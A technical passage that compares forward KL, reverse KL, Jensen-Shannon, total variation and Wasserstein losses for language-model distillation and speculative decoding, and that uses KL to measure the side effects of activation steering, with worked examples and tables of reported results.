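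Here h is the length of the vector representing each context, n is the number of contexts and d is the number of tokens. With the default values h = 128 and n = 2,048, the student's entropy is about 94% of the way from the teacher's entropy to the maximum possible.

Reverse KL has no equally simple identity in general. The same argument about the logits shows only that, over the tokens the student produces, the student's log-probabilities vary no more on average than the teacher's. That doesn't determine which model has the higher entropy. Zucchet and Linderman never saw reverse KL raise average entropy in their experiments with language models, although it could still do so in some contexts.

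### Entropy and training loss in pretrained models

Ordinary pretraining also minimizes forward KL, with the model as Q and the process that produced the training text as the "teacher" P. Researchers have only samples from that process, so they can't measure its entropy, H(P). But they can measure H(P) + KL(P‖Q), because this sum is the cross-entropy, which is the training loss. The identity therefore predicts that a trained model's average entropy equals its loss on its training data.

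Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters whose developers also released the training data. Entropy matched the loss closely on the data each model had last trained on. The same was true of eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models' entropy matched their loss on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data, as expected, since the identity holds only for the contexts a model is optimized on.

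Pretraining usually stops before the loss has fully converged, so the match could easily have failed, which makes it strong support for the identity. It also indicates that pretrained models err, on average, by spreading some probability over tokens that real text would not contain, not by being overconfident in the most likely ones.

Fine-tuning also uses forward KL, but it lowered entropy. This is consistent with the identity, which compares a model with its own teacher, because fine-tuning data are much less varied than web text. So "forward KL raises entropy" doesn't mean that entropy will rise during training.

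### Separating the divergence from the text

Zucchet and Linderman compared the effect of the divergence with that of the source of the text. They distilled three Qwen3 instruction-following models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into Qwen3-0.6B-Base, training on mathematics problems. They tried all four combinations of divergence and text source with each teacher, making twelve runs, and then measured the student's entropy on 200 problems from MATH500.

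Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher, both on the student's own text and on the teacher's. Training on the student's own text gave higher entropy, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of the choice of KL. Reverse KL therefore caused the loss of variety in on-policy distillation, and training on the student's own text slightly counteracted that loss.

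Each combination had only one random seed. The agreement across the three teachers is reassuring, but they are less independent than they look, because their developers distilled all of them from the same larger models and their entropies were almost identical.

The average entropy over a student's own answers gives more weight to long answers, so it can change just because different answers become long. Averaging within each answer first sometimes reverses the sign of a change. Zucchet and Linderman therefore also measured entropy on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, where this cannot happen, and again found that forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it. However, the runs do not test the exact identity, because low-precision arithmetic froze a parameter that controls the scale of the logits.

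Zhao and colleagues earlier used nearly the same setup and averaged their training curves over three runs. They also found that the direction of KL affected entropy much more than the source of the text did. When they trained on up to 4,096 tokens per answer, reverse KL brought entropy close to zero, and answers often ran on towards the length limit.

### Which direction gives a more accurate student

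Higher entropy doesn't by itself make a student better or worse at its task. In Zucchet and Linderman's runs, forward KL students lost accuracy when they sampled at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.6, which favours likely tokens, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on MATH500, compared with 42.9% for the original student. So some of the apparent damage from forward KL came from how the student sampled its answers.

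Two larger comparisons, one by Zhao and colleagues and the other by Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), reached different conclusions about accuracy. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz and colleagues independently varied the source of the text, the direction of KL and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They ran three seeds for each combination.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Piskorz and colleagues |
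|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Teacher | Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, first trained on each task |
| Tasks | Mathematics | Medicine, science and arithmetic |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10^(−7) | 10^(−5) or 5 × 10^(−5) |
| Effect of KL direction on accuracy | Reverse KL 2.45 points higher on average | Forward KL 71–73%, reverse KL 35–72% |
| Effect of text source on accuracy | Student's text 1.80 points higher on average | Best result 72% on student's text, 73% on teacher's |

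The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Piskorz and colleagues found that reverse KL was very sensitive to it, and they used rates 20 and 100 times the rate Zhao and colleagues used. Nobody has yet run both setups at the same learning rate. The length of the training text is a less likely explanation. The teachers' answers in Piskorz and colleagues' main tasks averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, but Zhao and colleagues found reverse KL's largest lead, 3.68 points, when they trained on 128 tokens.

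The logit gradients from the first section help explain the sensitivity. The forward KL gradient always lies between −1 and 1, but the reverse KL gradient contains ln[Q(x)/P(x)], which has no upper limit. A few tokens that are likely under the student but nearly impossible under the teacher can therefore dominate an update. Developers commonly limit the overall gradient's size to prevent this. When Piskorz and colleagues removed the limit, reverse KL did much worse, while forward KL still worked at the larger learning rates.

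The experiments also included texts sampled from mixtures of the student and teacher, as well as texts that exaggerated the differences between them. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine three given numbers to reach a target. At the lower learning rate, forward KL's accuracy varied by only 5.2 percentage points across the whole range of texts. Reverse KL did well on text that resembled the student's own and worse on text that resembled the teacher's. The usual practice of pairing reverse KL with the student's text therefore makes sense, because reverse KL needs that text. Forward KL works with either model's text, but using the teacher's takes less compute because a developer can generate it once and reuse it.

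The studies broadly agree that forward KL preserves more variety. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiment, forward KL had clearly higher pass@10 where the two directions had similar pass@1. In Zhao and colleagues' study, reverse KL led in average accuracy, but the lead did not carry over to pass@k, where reverse KL fell behind forward KL with 4,096-token training.

Variety also matters if reinforcement learning follows distillation. Zhao and colleagues ran long distillations from the 4-billion-parameter teacher, using text the students generated themselves. During reinforcement learning, the reverse KL student fell from about 45% to about 36% on MATH500, while the forward KL student rose from about 40% to about 45%. Piskorz and colleagues saw rewards collapse for students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate. But students distilled with reverse KL on the teacher's text at the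 higher rate ended up among the best, so the direction of the KL alone doesn't determine whether a student is a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

### What the source of the text changes

Some effects do depend on the text. When Piskorz and colleagues tested the Countdown students on harder problems with four numbers, those trained on text closer to their own did 10–15% better, with both forward and reverse KL. In a separate test on longer mathematics problems, reverse KL on the student's own text had the highest accuracy, but they ran each combination only once.

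Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, average performance on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever text the student trained on. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In the previous section, training on a model's own answers greatly reduced forgetting. Piskorz and colleagues' result suggests that this benefit doesn't necessarily extend to distillation, and that comparisons should control for the learning rate before attributing differences in forgetting to the training text.

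In another experiment, the source of the training text and the divergence had an effect only in combination. Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student did the same. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly continued to answer in English. With any of the other three combinations, they switched to Spanish almost completely. A likely reason is that the teacher still gives English continuations a reasonable probability when an answer has begun in English, and reverse KL doesn't require the student to cover the Spanish ones. If the result extends beyond language, training with reverse KL on the student's own text could help developers transfer a teacher's skills without its unwanted habits.

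A lower KL in either direction doesn't guarantee a better student. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students on answers the students had written to problems they usually failed. KL kept falling while accuracy declined, probably because the teacher was continuing answers that already contained errors. Most of their accuracy tests used only 30 problems, so the size of the decline is very uncertain.

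### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

Distillation could also use different divergences at different tokens. In mathematics, the teacher often puts nearly all its probability on one next token but sometimes spreads it over several reasonable ones. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that standard on-policy distillation loses many of these alternatives. A Qwen3-8B teacher had an entropy of at least 1 nat at 18.5% of tokens, compared with only 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL.

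Their method applies reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats, typically at 15–20% of tokens. The student generates all the training text. Compared with reverse KL alone, the method raised average pass@8 over six mathematics benchmarks by 1.37 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.39 for one with 1.7 billion and 5.05 for one with 4 billion. Average accuracy rose by 1.16, 0.99 and 1.80 points, respectively.

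The largest gain, 5.05 points, is less solid than it looks. More than half of it comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and the student solved only three more problems on each.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the position of the forward KL matters by comparing several versions using the 1.7-billion-parameter student. The table gives pass@8 in per cent.

| Benchmark | Reverse KL only | Forward KL only | Reverse KL, with forward KL everywhere | Reverse KL, with forward KL where the teacher is uncertain |
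|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.80 | 85.00 | 86.20 | 87.60 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.00 | 67.50 | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.67 | 13.33 | 20.00 | 16.67 |

Adding forward KL at every position did about as well on pass@8 as adding it only at positions chosen by the teacher's entropy. The selective version had higher average accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Adding forward KL at a random 20% of positions did worse than either. These results support combining forward and reverse KL more clearly than they support choosing positions by the teacher's entropy.

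Jin and colleagues estimate reverse KL from the single token the student sampled, but compute the added forward KL term over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in that term. A fairer test would compute both directions over the same set of tokens.

An entropy bonus kept the student's entropy about as high as the new method did, but accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks. The student trained with the bonus was also further from the teacher in forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain. A student can match its teacher's entropy and still spread its probability over the wrong tokens.

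### A paper and code that use different directions

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own answers. The teacher is the same model with a worked example in its prompt. Zucchet and Linderman note that the paper's main equation and algorithm use reverse KL, but the code uses forward KL. The paper mentions in passing that forward KL worked best in practice.

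The measured results are still valid, but they are results for forward KL. In one experiment, the model learned facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. In other experiments, it learned new skills and forgot much less. These results are not evidence that reverse KL helps a model learn or prevents it from forgetting.

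The main conclusion, that training on the model's own text matters, is less affected. Shenfeld and colleagues' method did better than distillation on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, but they describe the loss for that distillation only as "a KL loss". The comparison isolates the source of the text only if that loss was forward KL, because using reverse KL would have changed the direction as well.

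The paper's theory is harder to reconcile with the code. Shenfeld and colleagues show that their objective is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for answers that the worked example makes more likely. The proof relies on the gradient of reverse KL, so it does not explain what the forward KL training did. They also found that the method improved pass@k for k up to 128. This would have been surprising evidence against a loss of variety if they had used reverse KL, but it is roughly what one would expect of forward KL from Zucchet and Linderman's analysis.

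## Jensen-Shannon mixtures and unlikely tokens in distillation

Distillation programs often offer a compromise between forward and reverse KL, the generalized Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence introduced in the first section. For a teacher P, a student Q and a weight λ between 0 and 1,

M = λP + (1 − λ)Q

JS_λ = λ KL(P‖M) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like forward KL when its mixture weight is near 0 and like reverse KL when the weight is near 1. At exactly 0 and 1 the formula gives zero, so programs use forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1 instead.

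The weight λ determines how heavily the student is penalized for omitting the teacher's tokens relative to adding its own. A token that only the teacher assigns probability to adds λ ln(1/λ) to the divergence per unit of that probability, and a token that only the student assigns probability to adds (1 − λ) ln[1/(1 − λ)] per unit. Both penalties are 0.35 at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 0.9 the penalty is 0.09 for an omission and 0.23 for an addition.

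The gradient for the student's logit of token x is

(1 − λ) Q(x) [ln(Q(x)/M(x)) − KL(Q‖M)]

This is the reverse KL gradient with M in place of P, multiplied by 1 − λ. Since M(x) is at least (1 − λ)Q(x), ln[Q(x)/M(x)] cannot exceed ln[1/(1 − λ)], or 0.69 at λ = 0.5. JS therefore avoids the very large updates that reverse KL can produce.

However, the factor Q(x) remains, so JS does little to restore a token that the student has almost dropped. For the third token of model A in the first section, the JS gradient at λ = 0.5 is −0.00003. Multiplying by 4, which matches JS to KL for small changes, gives −0.00012, compared with −0.00999 for forward KL. In this respect, JS is much closer to reverse KL than to a midpoint between forward and reverse KL.

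Papers also disagree about which model the weight applies to. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) recommends a weight of 0.25 and describes the mixture as 75% teacher and 25% student, but its formula puts the weight on P, which it calls the true distribution. If P is the teacher, the mixture is 25% teacher and 75% student. The method beat ordinary forward KL distillation by an average of 1.3 percentage points over nine benchmarks, but it also trained the student to match the teacher's internal activations, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the weight.

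### Entropy collapse in self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, such as a correct answer. The student sees only the question.

Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct this way on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the teacher received a successful one. By default, λ was 0.5 and the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at each step.

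Entropy fell smoothly as λ shifted the divergence from forward towards reverse KL, and it collapsed at pure reverse KL. Conditioning the teacher on a correct answer narrows its output distribution, and training with reverse KL makes the student's narrower still. The next teacher inherits the student's narrower distribution, so variety falls further with each round.

At λ = 0.5, entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the current student. A moving-average teacher prevented this and behaved much like a fixed teacher. But the reverse KL run also used a moving-average teacher, so updating the teacher slowly did not prevent collapse under every divergence.

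Each chemistry curve comes from one run, but a three-seed repeat with Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems gave the same pattern. At a learning rate of 10^(−5), reverse KL left the model less accurate than before training, while versions closer to forward KL kept improving up to 3 × 10^(−5). The chemistry settings in which entropy did not collapse differed in accuracy by only a few percentage points.

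A longer run on the mathematics problems, with one seed per weight, showed a less gradual effect. After 500 steps, pure forward KL (weight 0) had raised entropy above its starting level, while weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 had all lowered it. The largest gap was between 0 and 0.25. Zucchet and Linderman's small network also changed abruptly with λ once training had converged. The factor Q(x) may contribute, since any weight above zero weakens the pull on tokens to which the student assigns almost no probability.

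Reverse KL can still work in self-distillation. In *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) show the teacher both successful and failed answers to the same question. They use JS for code, science and tool use, but reverse KL for mathematics, where they say it makes training more stable. Their Qwen3-4B model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 17.9% to 25.4%. These results show that collapse is not inevitable, but they do not contradict the chemistry experiment, which changed the divergence and kept the task fixed.

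### Entropy above the teacher's

The opposite problem appears when the teacher stays fixed and the student minimizes forward KL. *E2-OPSD* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) found that the student's entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there, which it calls "entropy overshoot". The teacher was the original model with the reference solution in its prompt.

The entropy identity from the previous section predicts such an excess. A student without access to the solution can't fully match a teacher that has it, and under forward KL the remaining divergence becomes extra entropy. The identity may not hold exactly here, because the program caps each token's contribution to the loss and the student's text changes during training.

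Liu and colleagues replaced the reference solution with a similar solved problem, so the teacher still had to work out the answer. They also chose the direction of KL at each token, using forward KL if the student's entropy is no higher than the teacher's and reverse KL otherwise. A weight reduces the update where the two entropies are nearly equal.

On four mathematics contests, Qwen3-1.7B scored 44.5% before training and 44.6% after ordinary self-distillation with forward KL. Using a similar problem raised the score to 46.0%, and switching KL directions alone raised it to 47.6%. The full method reached 48.9%. On the three other models, the full method beat ordinary self-distillation by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

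Switching also beat an equal mixture of the two KLs in a separate comparison where the prompt included the reference solution. The mixture pushes the student in both directions regardless of its current entropy. The result supports adjusting the divergence during training, but the forward KL baseline had learned so little that the experiment can't show how well a tuned fixed divergence would do.

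### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

If a teacher has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its full predictions for a 7,000-token answer contain more than a billion probabilities. Keeping 16 tokens at each position reduces this to 112,000. Some serving software returns only the most likely tokens anyway.

The developer then has to decide which model's most likely tokens to keep and what to do with the remaining probability, the tail. The developer can renormalize, scaling up the kept probabilities until they sum to one, or can pool the tail and treat it as one more token.

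For example, suppose there are five tokens, the teacher's distribution is P = (0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02), the student's is Q = (0.40, 0.20, 0.04, 0.06, 0.30), and the program keeps two tokens. The teacher's two most likely tokens are the first and second, while the student's are the first and fifth.

| Tokens in the calculation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.091 |
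| Teacher's top two, renormalized | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's top two and a bucket | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.063 |
| Student's top two, renormalized | 0.426 | 0.808 | 0.127 |
| Student's top two and a bucket | 0.279 | 0.579 | 0.086 |

Renormalizing over the teacher's top two tokens makes the two distributions identical, because both models make the first token twice as likely as the second, even though the student puts 40% of its probability on other tokens and the teacher only 10%. Renormalizing over the student's top two exaggerates the difference between the models. Putting the remaining tokens in a single bucket can understate the difference but not exaggerate it, because merging outcomes never increases an f-divergence.

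The choices also affect training. Zucchet and Linderman's chemistry runs kept the student's most likely tokens. Keeping fewer tokens raised entropy when they used a bucket but had little effect when they renormalized. In their small network, the pattern early in training reversed when the teacher selected the tokens.

### How renormalizing lets the tail grow

*Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) explains why renormalizing over the teacher's tokens can make a student worse. The loss gives no gradient to the logits of tail tokens, and its gradients on the kept logits sum to zero. The tail can still grow, because equal and opposite changes in two logits do not have equal effects on probability.

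Suppose that, after renormalizing, the student gives two kept tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the teacher gives each 0.5. The reverse KL gradients on their logits are 0.222 and −0.222, so a training step lowers the first logit as much as it raises the second. But the first token is four times as likely, so the two tokens together lose probability to the tail.

For independently adjustable logits, Huang and Wei prove that the change in the tail's total probability t over a small step of size η is approximately

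η t(1 − t) Cov[Q̄(x), ln(Q̄(x)/P̄(x))]

where Q̄ and P̄ are the renormalized distributions and the covariance is under Q̄. The tail grows when the student is most overconfident in its own favourite tokens, and can shrink when the student is too unsure of the teacher's favourites. Real models share parameters across tokens and contexts, so the formula explains a tendency but does not guarantee it.

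Their remedy is the bucket. Its reverse KL loss equals the full reverse KL minus

t KL(Q_tail‖P_tail)

where Q_tail and P_tail are the two models' distributions within the tail. In the five-token example, this missing part is 0.4 × 0.726, or 0.291, exactly the gap between 0.602 and 0.311. The approximation improves as the student's tail shrinks.

Huang and Wei trained three students on their own answers to mathematics problems, keeping only the teacher's top 16 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, in per cent, and includes a version that estimates reverse KL from only the sampled token.

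| Student | Sampled token | Renormalized | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.23 | 33.42 | 38.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.62 | 10.60 | 18.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.27 | 42.22 | 44.62 |

The bucket scored 2.4 to 8.1 points higher than renormalizing, but only 0.4 to 3.0 points higher than using the sampled token. Much of the larger gain therefore comes from replacing a poor loss. For the Qwen2.5 student, renormalizing raised the tail's probability to about 0.6 and entropy to about 6 nats, while the bucket kept the tail near zero and entropy below 1.5 nats.

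The apparent damage also depended on how the student sampled its answers. At temperature 1, accuracy on MATH500 fell from above 70% to below 20% as the tail grew. In the final evaluation, which used temperature 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, the same combination of student, teacher and loss scored 68.8%. The student had probably kept much of its ability to rank the likely tokens but was sampling too many unlikely ones at temperature 1.

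Leaving out the tail without renormalizing is much worse. In the five-token example, the reverse KL sum over the teacher's top two tokens is −0.243. Each remaining term, Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)], is smallest when Q(x) = P(x)/e, so the loss is lowest when at least 63% of the student's probability is in the tail. Accuracy on MATH500 was 3.35% with this loss, compared with 77.88% with the bucket.

Keeping the student's top tokens prevented the tail from growing, but the tested pair's answers ran to the length limit within 50 steps. With renormalization, average accuracy was 29.78% for the student's tokens and 30.18% for the teacher's. With the bucket, the same student reached 30.43% with two tokens kept and 30.86% with 32. So the bucket made little difference for this pair, and even less for a student that started close to its teacher.

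### Reverse KL and the tokens around the target

Reverse KL over the full vocabulary can also raise a token's probability too far. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* separates the target token m, the next token in the training text, from all the others:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_m‖P_m) + (1 − Q(m)) KL(Q̂‖P̂)

Q_m and P_m are distributions over two outcomes, either m or any other token. Q̂ and P̂ are the distributions over the other tokens, each rescaled to sum to one. The student can reduce the second term by matching the teacher on those tokens, or just by making m more likely, which shrinks the factor in front.

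The second term's gradient on the target logit is

−Q(m)(1 − Q(m)) KL(Q̂‖P̂)

When the student Q matches the teacher P on the target token's probability, the reverse KL gradient for the target logit is never positive, so training keeps raising that logit while the two models differ on other tokens. Take P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Q = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), with the first token as the target. Both give the target probability 0.6, but the reverse KL gradient is −0.132, which pushes the student's probability above 0.6. The forward KL gradient, Q(m) − P(m), is zero.

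The correction, Diversity-aware Reverse KL (DRKL), replaces the factor 1 − Q(m) with a constant γ, usually 0.5 or 1. The second term then has no gradient on the target logit. The student also learns more about the other tokens, because they get more weight. When the target has a probability of 0.95, their weight rises from 0.05 to γ, a 10- or 20-fold increase for the usual values.

The paper tested DRKL on teacher-generated answers to general instructions. The table gives the average ROUGE-L score over five test sets. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer.

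| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | DRKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 16.66 | 19.34 | 18.61 | 20.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 19.55 | 20.51 | 20.71 | 21.51 |
| OPT 1.3B | 20.91 | 21.07 | 21.36 | 23.11 |

DRKL also had the highest average of all the losses tested, with five random seeds for each score. However, the students sampled at temperature 1, which disadvantaged forward KL in the previous section's experiments. Forward KL may trail by less at a lower temperature.

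The gain in variety was much smaller. Distinct-2, which measures the share of different two-word sequences, was 0.755 under forward KL, 0.601 under reverse KL and 0.622 under DRKL, so DRKL recovered about 14% of the gap between reverse and forward KL. Since DRKL removes the push on the target and also gives the other tokens more weight, its better scores may owe more to the extra supervision than to restored diversity. An experiment that made only one of these changes would separate their effects.

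### Total variation in speculative decoding

Total variation (TV) has an exact practical meaning in speculative decoding, a way to speed up a large model. A small draft model with distribution Q proposes a token, and the large model, with distribution P, accepts token x with probability min(1, P(x)/Q(x)). The overall chance of acceptance is

Σ Q(x) min(1, P(x)/Q(x)) = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) = 1 − TV(P, Q)

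In the five-token example, TV is 0.31 and the large model accepts 69% of proposals. After a rejection, the program samples a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability, in proportion to max(P(x) − Q(x), 0). The output therefore follows the large model's distribution exactly. A poor draft model slows generation but does not change the quality of the text.

If every proposal had the same independent 69% chance of acceptance and the draft model proposed four tokens at a time, each check by the large model would produce 2.7 tokens on average. Reducing TV to 0.21 would raise that average to 3.3.

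This makes TV the natural measure of a draft model, but not necessarily the best training loss. Suppose the large model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.9 and the draft model gives it 0.0001. The gradient on that token's logit is about −0.0001 for TV and about −0.9 for forward KL, so a draft model trained with TV learns very slowly when it has nearly ruled out a token the large model favors.

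*DistillSpec* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) trained draft models on their own generated text and compared several divergences. It made speculative decoding 10% to 45% faster than with an undistilled draft model, and the best divergence depended on the task and on how the large model sampled its text. Minimizing TV was therefore not always the best way to increase acceptance, even though there is an exact formula for acceptance.

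### Wasserstein distances between different vocabularies

All the losses above require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, but a Wasserstein distance can compare models with different vocabularies if we define a penalty for moving probability between their tokens. Earlier, the Sinkhorn approximation made such distances practical to compute in reinforcement learning, with penalties based on token embeddings.

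*Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that needs no embeddings. The method sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest, pads the shorter list with zeros, and adds up the absolute differences between the lists. This is fast, but it ignores which token each probability belongs to. If the teacher gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, a student with the two reversed has a distance of zero.

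The method therefore adds this distance to ordinary next-token training, which supplies the missing information about which token is right. Any improvement over that training alone is evidence that knowing how certain the teacher is helps the student. It is not evidence that the distance recognizes similar meanings, because sorting the lists discards the tokens' meanings.

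## Measuring the side effects of steering

To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations. They can find this vector by running the model on texts with and without some property, such as politeness, and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the property from the activations, and use its weights as the vector.

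Evaluators want steering to change the target behaviour and nothing else. They can test the target behaviour directly. To measure other changes, they often report the KL divergence between the next-token distributions without steering (P) and with it (Q).

The KL divergence between steered and unsteered outputs is easiest to interpret on text where steering should change nothing, because on other text it also includes the intended change. KL-then-steer, a 2024 method, fine-tuned a model to keep this divergence small on harmless prompts, where steering should have no effect, and then steered the fine-tuned model.

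### Intended and unintended change in one number

Suppose a prompt ends with "The visitor was my", and a researcher steers the model from male towards female words. "Father" and "mother" differ only in gender, as do "uncle" and "aunt". "Friend" has no gender. The table gives the probabilities before steering and after two possible edits.

| Token | Unsteered | Clean edit | Leaky edit |
|---|---|---|---|
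| father | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| mother | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.190 |
| uncle | 0.285 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| aunt | 0.015 | 0.285 | 0.114 |
| friend | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.680 |

Both edits raise the female words' share of the paired words' probability from 5% to 95%. The clean edit moves probability only within each pair, while the leaky edit also moves 48 percentage points of probability from the pairs to "friend".

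The next table compares each edit with the unsteered model, first over all tokens and then off-target. The off-target columns treat each pair as a single outcome, so moving probability from "father" to "mother" does not count.

| Measure | All tokens, clean | All tokens, leaky | Off-target, clean | Off-target, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 2.12 | 2.61 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Reverse KL | 2.12 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.54 |
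| Jensen-Shannon | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Total variation | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Chi-squared | 13.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

Over all tokens, the leaky edit changes the distribution more than the clean edit by forward KL and TV, but less by reverse KL, JS and chi-squared. The clean edit gives more probability to "mother" and "aunt", which were rare before, and under the last three measures this intended change is larger than the leak. By all five measures, only the leaky edit does any off-target damage.

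Total KL is also low for edits that do too little. If the clean edit stopped at a female share of 50%, its forward KL would be only 0.40. A fair comparison of steering methods therefore has to hold the success of the edit fixed.

The example is invented. The four studies below can't show how often such reversals happen in real steering, because each uses KL as its only divergence between outputs.

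### Off-target KL and changes in rank

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, split KL in the same way as the example. Let s be the unsteered model's total probability on the paired tokens. If steering changes the split between the two members equally in every pair, then

KL(P‖Q) = s × KL(P_split‖Q_split) + KL(P_off‖Q_off)

The first term measures the intended change, and the second measures the off-target change. In the example, s is 0.8 and the first term is 2.12 for both edits, so the difference between their forward KLs comes entirely from the off-target change.

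Reverse KL splits in the same way, but its first term is multiplied by the steered model's total probability on the pairs. A leak lowers that total. In the leaky edit, the total falls from 0.8 to 0.32, which cuts the first term from 2.12 to 0.85. Minimizing reverse KL can therefore encourage a leak.

Park and colleagues use this difference to explain why ordinary steering leaks. They steer the last activation before the output, where each token x has a vector γ(x) and the activation λ gives it a logit of λ·γ(x). Ordinary steering, which they call Euclidean, adds a multiple of the probe vector β to λ. Their alternative, dual steering, adds it to the average token vector instead:

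Σ Q(x) γ(x) = Σ P(x) γ(x) + tβ

They prove that when a solution exists, dual steering reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible forward KL. If the probe score fully determines the split within the pairs, fixing the score also fixes the first term of the formula, so dual steering minimizes off-target KL as well. Euclidean steering solves a similar problem with reverse KL.

The average token vector has to remain an average of existing token vectors, so the program takes many small steps in λ and recalculates the direction at each one. When the model is nearly certain of a few tokens, the right direction may not exist, so the program adds a small correction that first makes the distribution less concentrated.

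The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to captions. For one test sentence, the goal was to shift probability from verbs such as "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering moved much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. Euclidean steering of MetaCLIP-2 from cats to dogs temporarily made a picture of both animals the top result.

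Park and colleagues compared the methods at equal probabilities of the target concept, which avoids favouring weak edits. Dual steering generally had lower off-target KL. But when the steering vector was the difference between average activations, Euclidean steering also kept off-target KL low for several concepts, because the total probability on the pairs barely changed.

A second measure still separated the methods in such cases. It records how far the off-target outcomes z change places when ordered by probability:

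Σ P_off(z) × |1/rank_Q(z) − 1/rank_P(z)|

Suppose the top two outcomes have probabilities 0.41 and 0.39, and steering swaps them. KL is 0.001, but the rank measure is 0.40. If steering instead changes the probabilities of three outcomes from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.60, 0.24, 0.16), KL is 20 times larger and the rank measure is zero. By the rank measure, Euclidean steering could do substantial damage even where its off-target KL was low, and dual steering remained the better method.

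The effect of a change in rank depends on how the program picks each token. If it always picks the most likely one, swapping the top two changes the text. If it samples from the probabilities, a shift of two percentage points will usually go unnoticed.

Off-target KL also requires a list of token pairs that differ only in the property being steered. Park and colleagues used the language model Claude to help build a list of more than 300 pairs for changes such as verb endings and English to French. A property like honesty has no obvious list of such pairs. The experiments also steered only the last layer, whereas most steering happens earlier in the network.

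The program that calculates off-target KL adds a small constant to the probabilities to keep the result stable when they approach zero. This makes forward KL less sensitive to the loss of a rare token, the change it normally penalizes most. Off-target KL is therefore better at detecting changes in the bulk of the distribution than changes in rare but important behaviours.

### The KL of a small step

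Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use KL to choose the steering vector in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. They also steer the last activation, and their method relies on a formula for the KL of a small step.

Let u be the steering vector and W the matrix that turns activations into logits. Steering changes the logit of token x by δ(x), the matching entry of Wu. The new probabilities are

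Q(x) = P(x) exp(δ(x)) / S, where S = Σ P(x) exp(δ(x))

The logarithm of Q(x)/P(x) is therefore δ(x) − ln S, and averaging it under Q gives reverse KL exactly:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) δ(x) − ln S

When δ is small, the first term is approximately the mean of δ under P plus its variance, and ln S is approximately the mean plus half the variance. Subtracting leaves

KL(Q‖P) ≈ ½ Var_P(δ) = ½ uᵀFu

where F = Wᵀ[diag(P) − PPᵀ]W is the Fisher information matrix. KL is thus about half the squared step, weighted by how sensitive the output is in that direction. Doubling a small step quadruples KL. A vector that raises every logit equally costs nothing, however long it is, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Forward KL has the same approximation, in line with the small-change rule from the first section.

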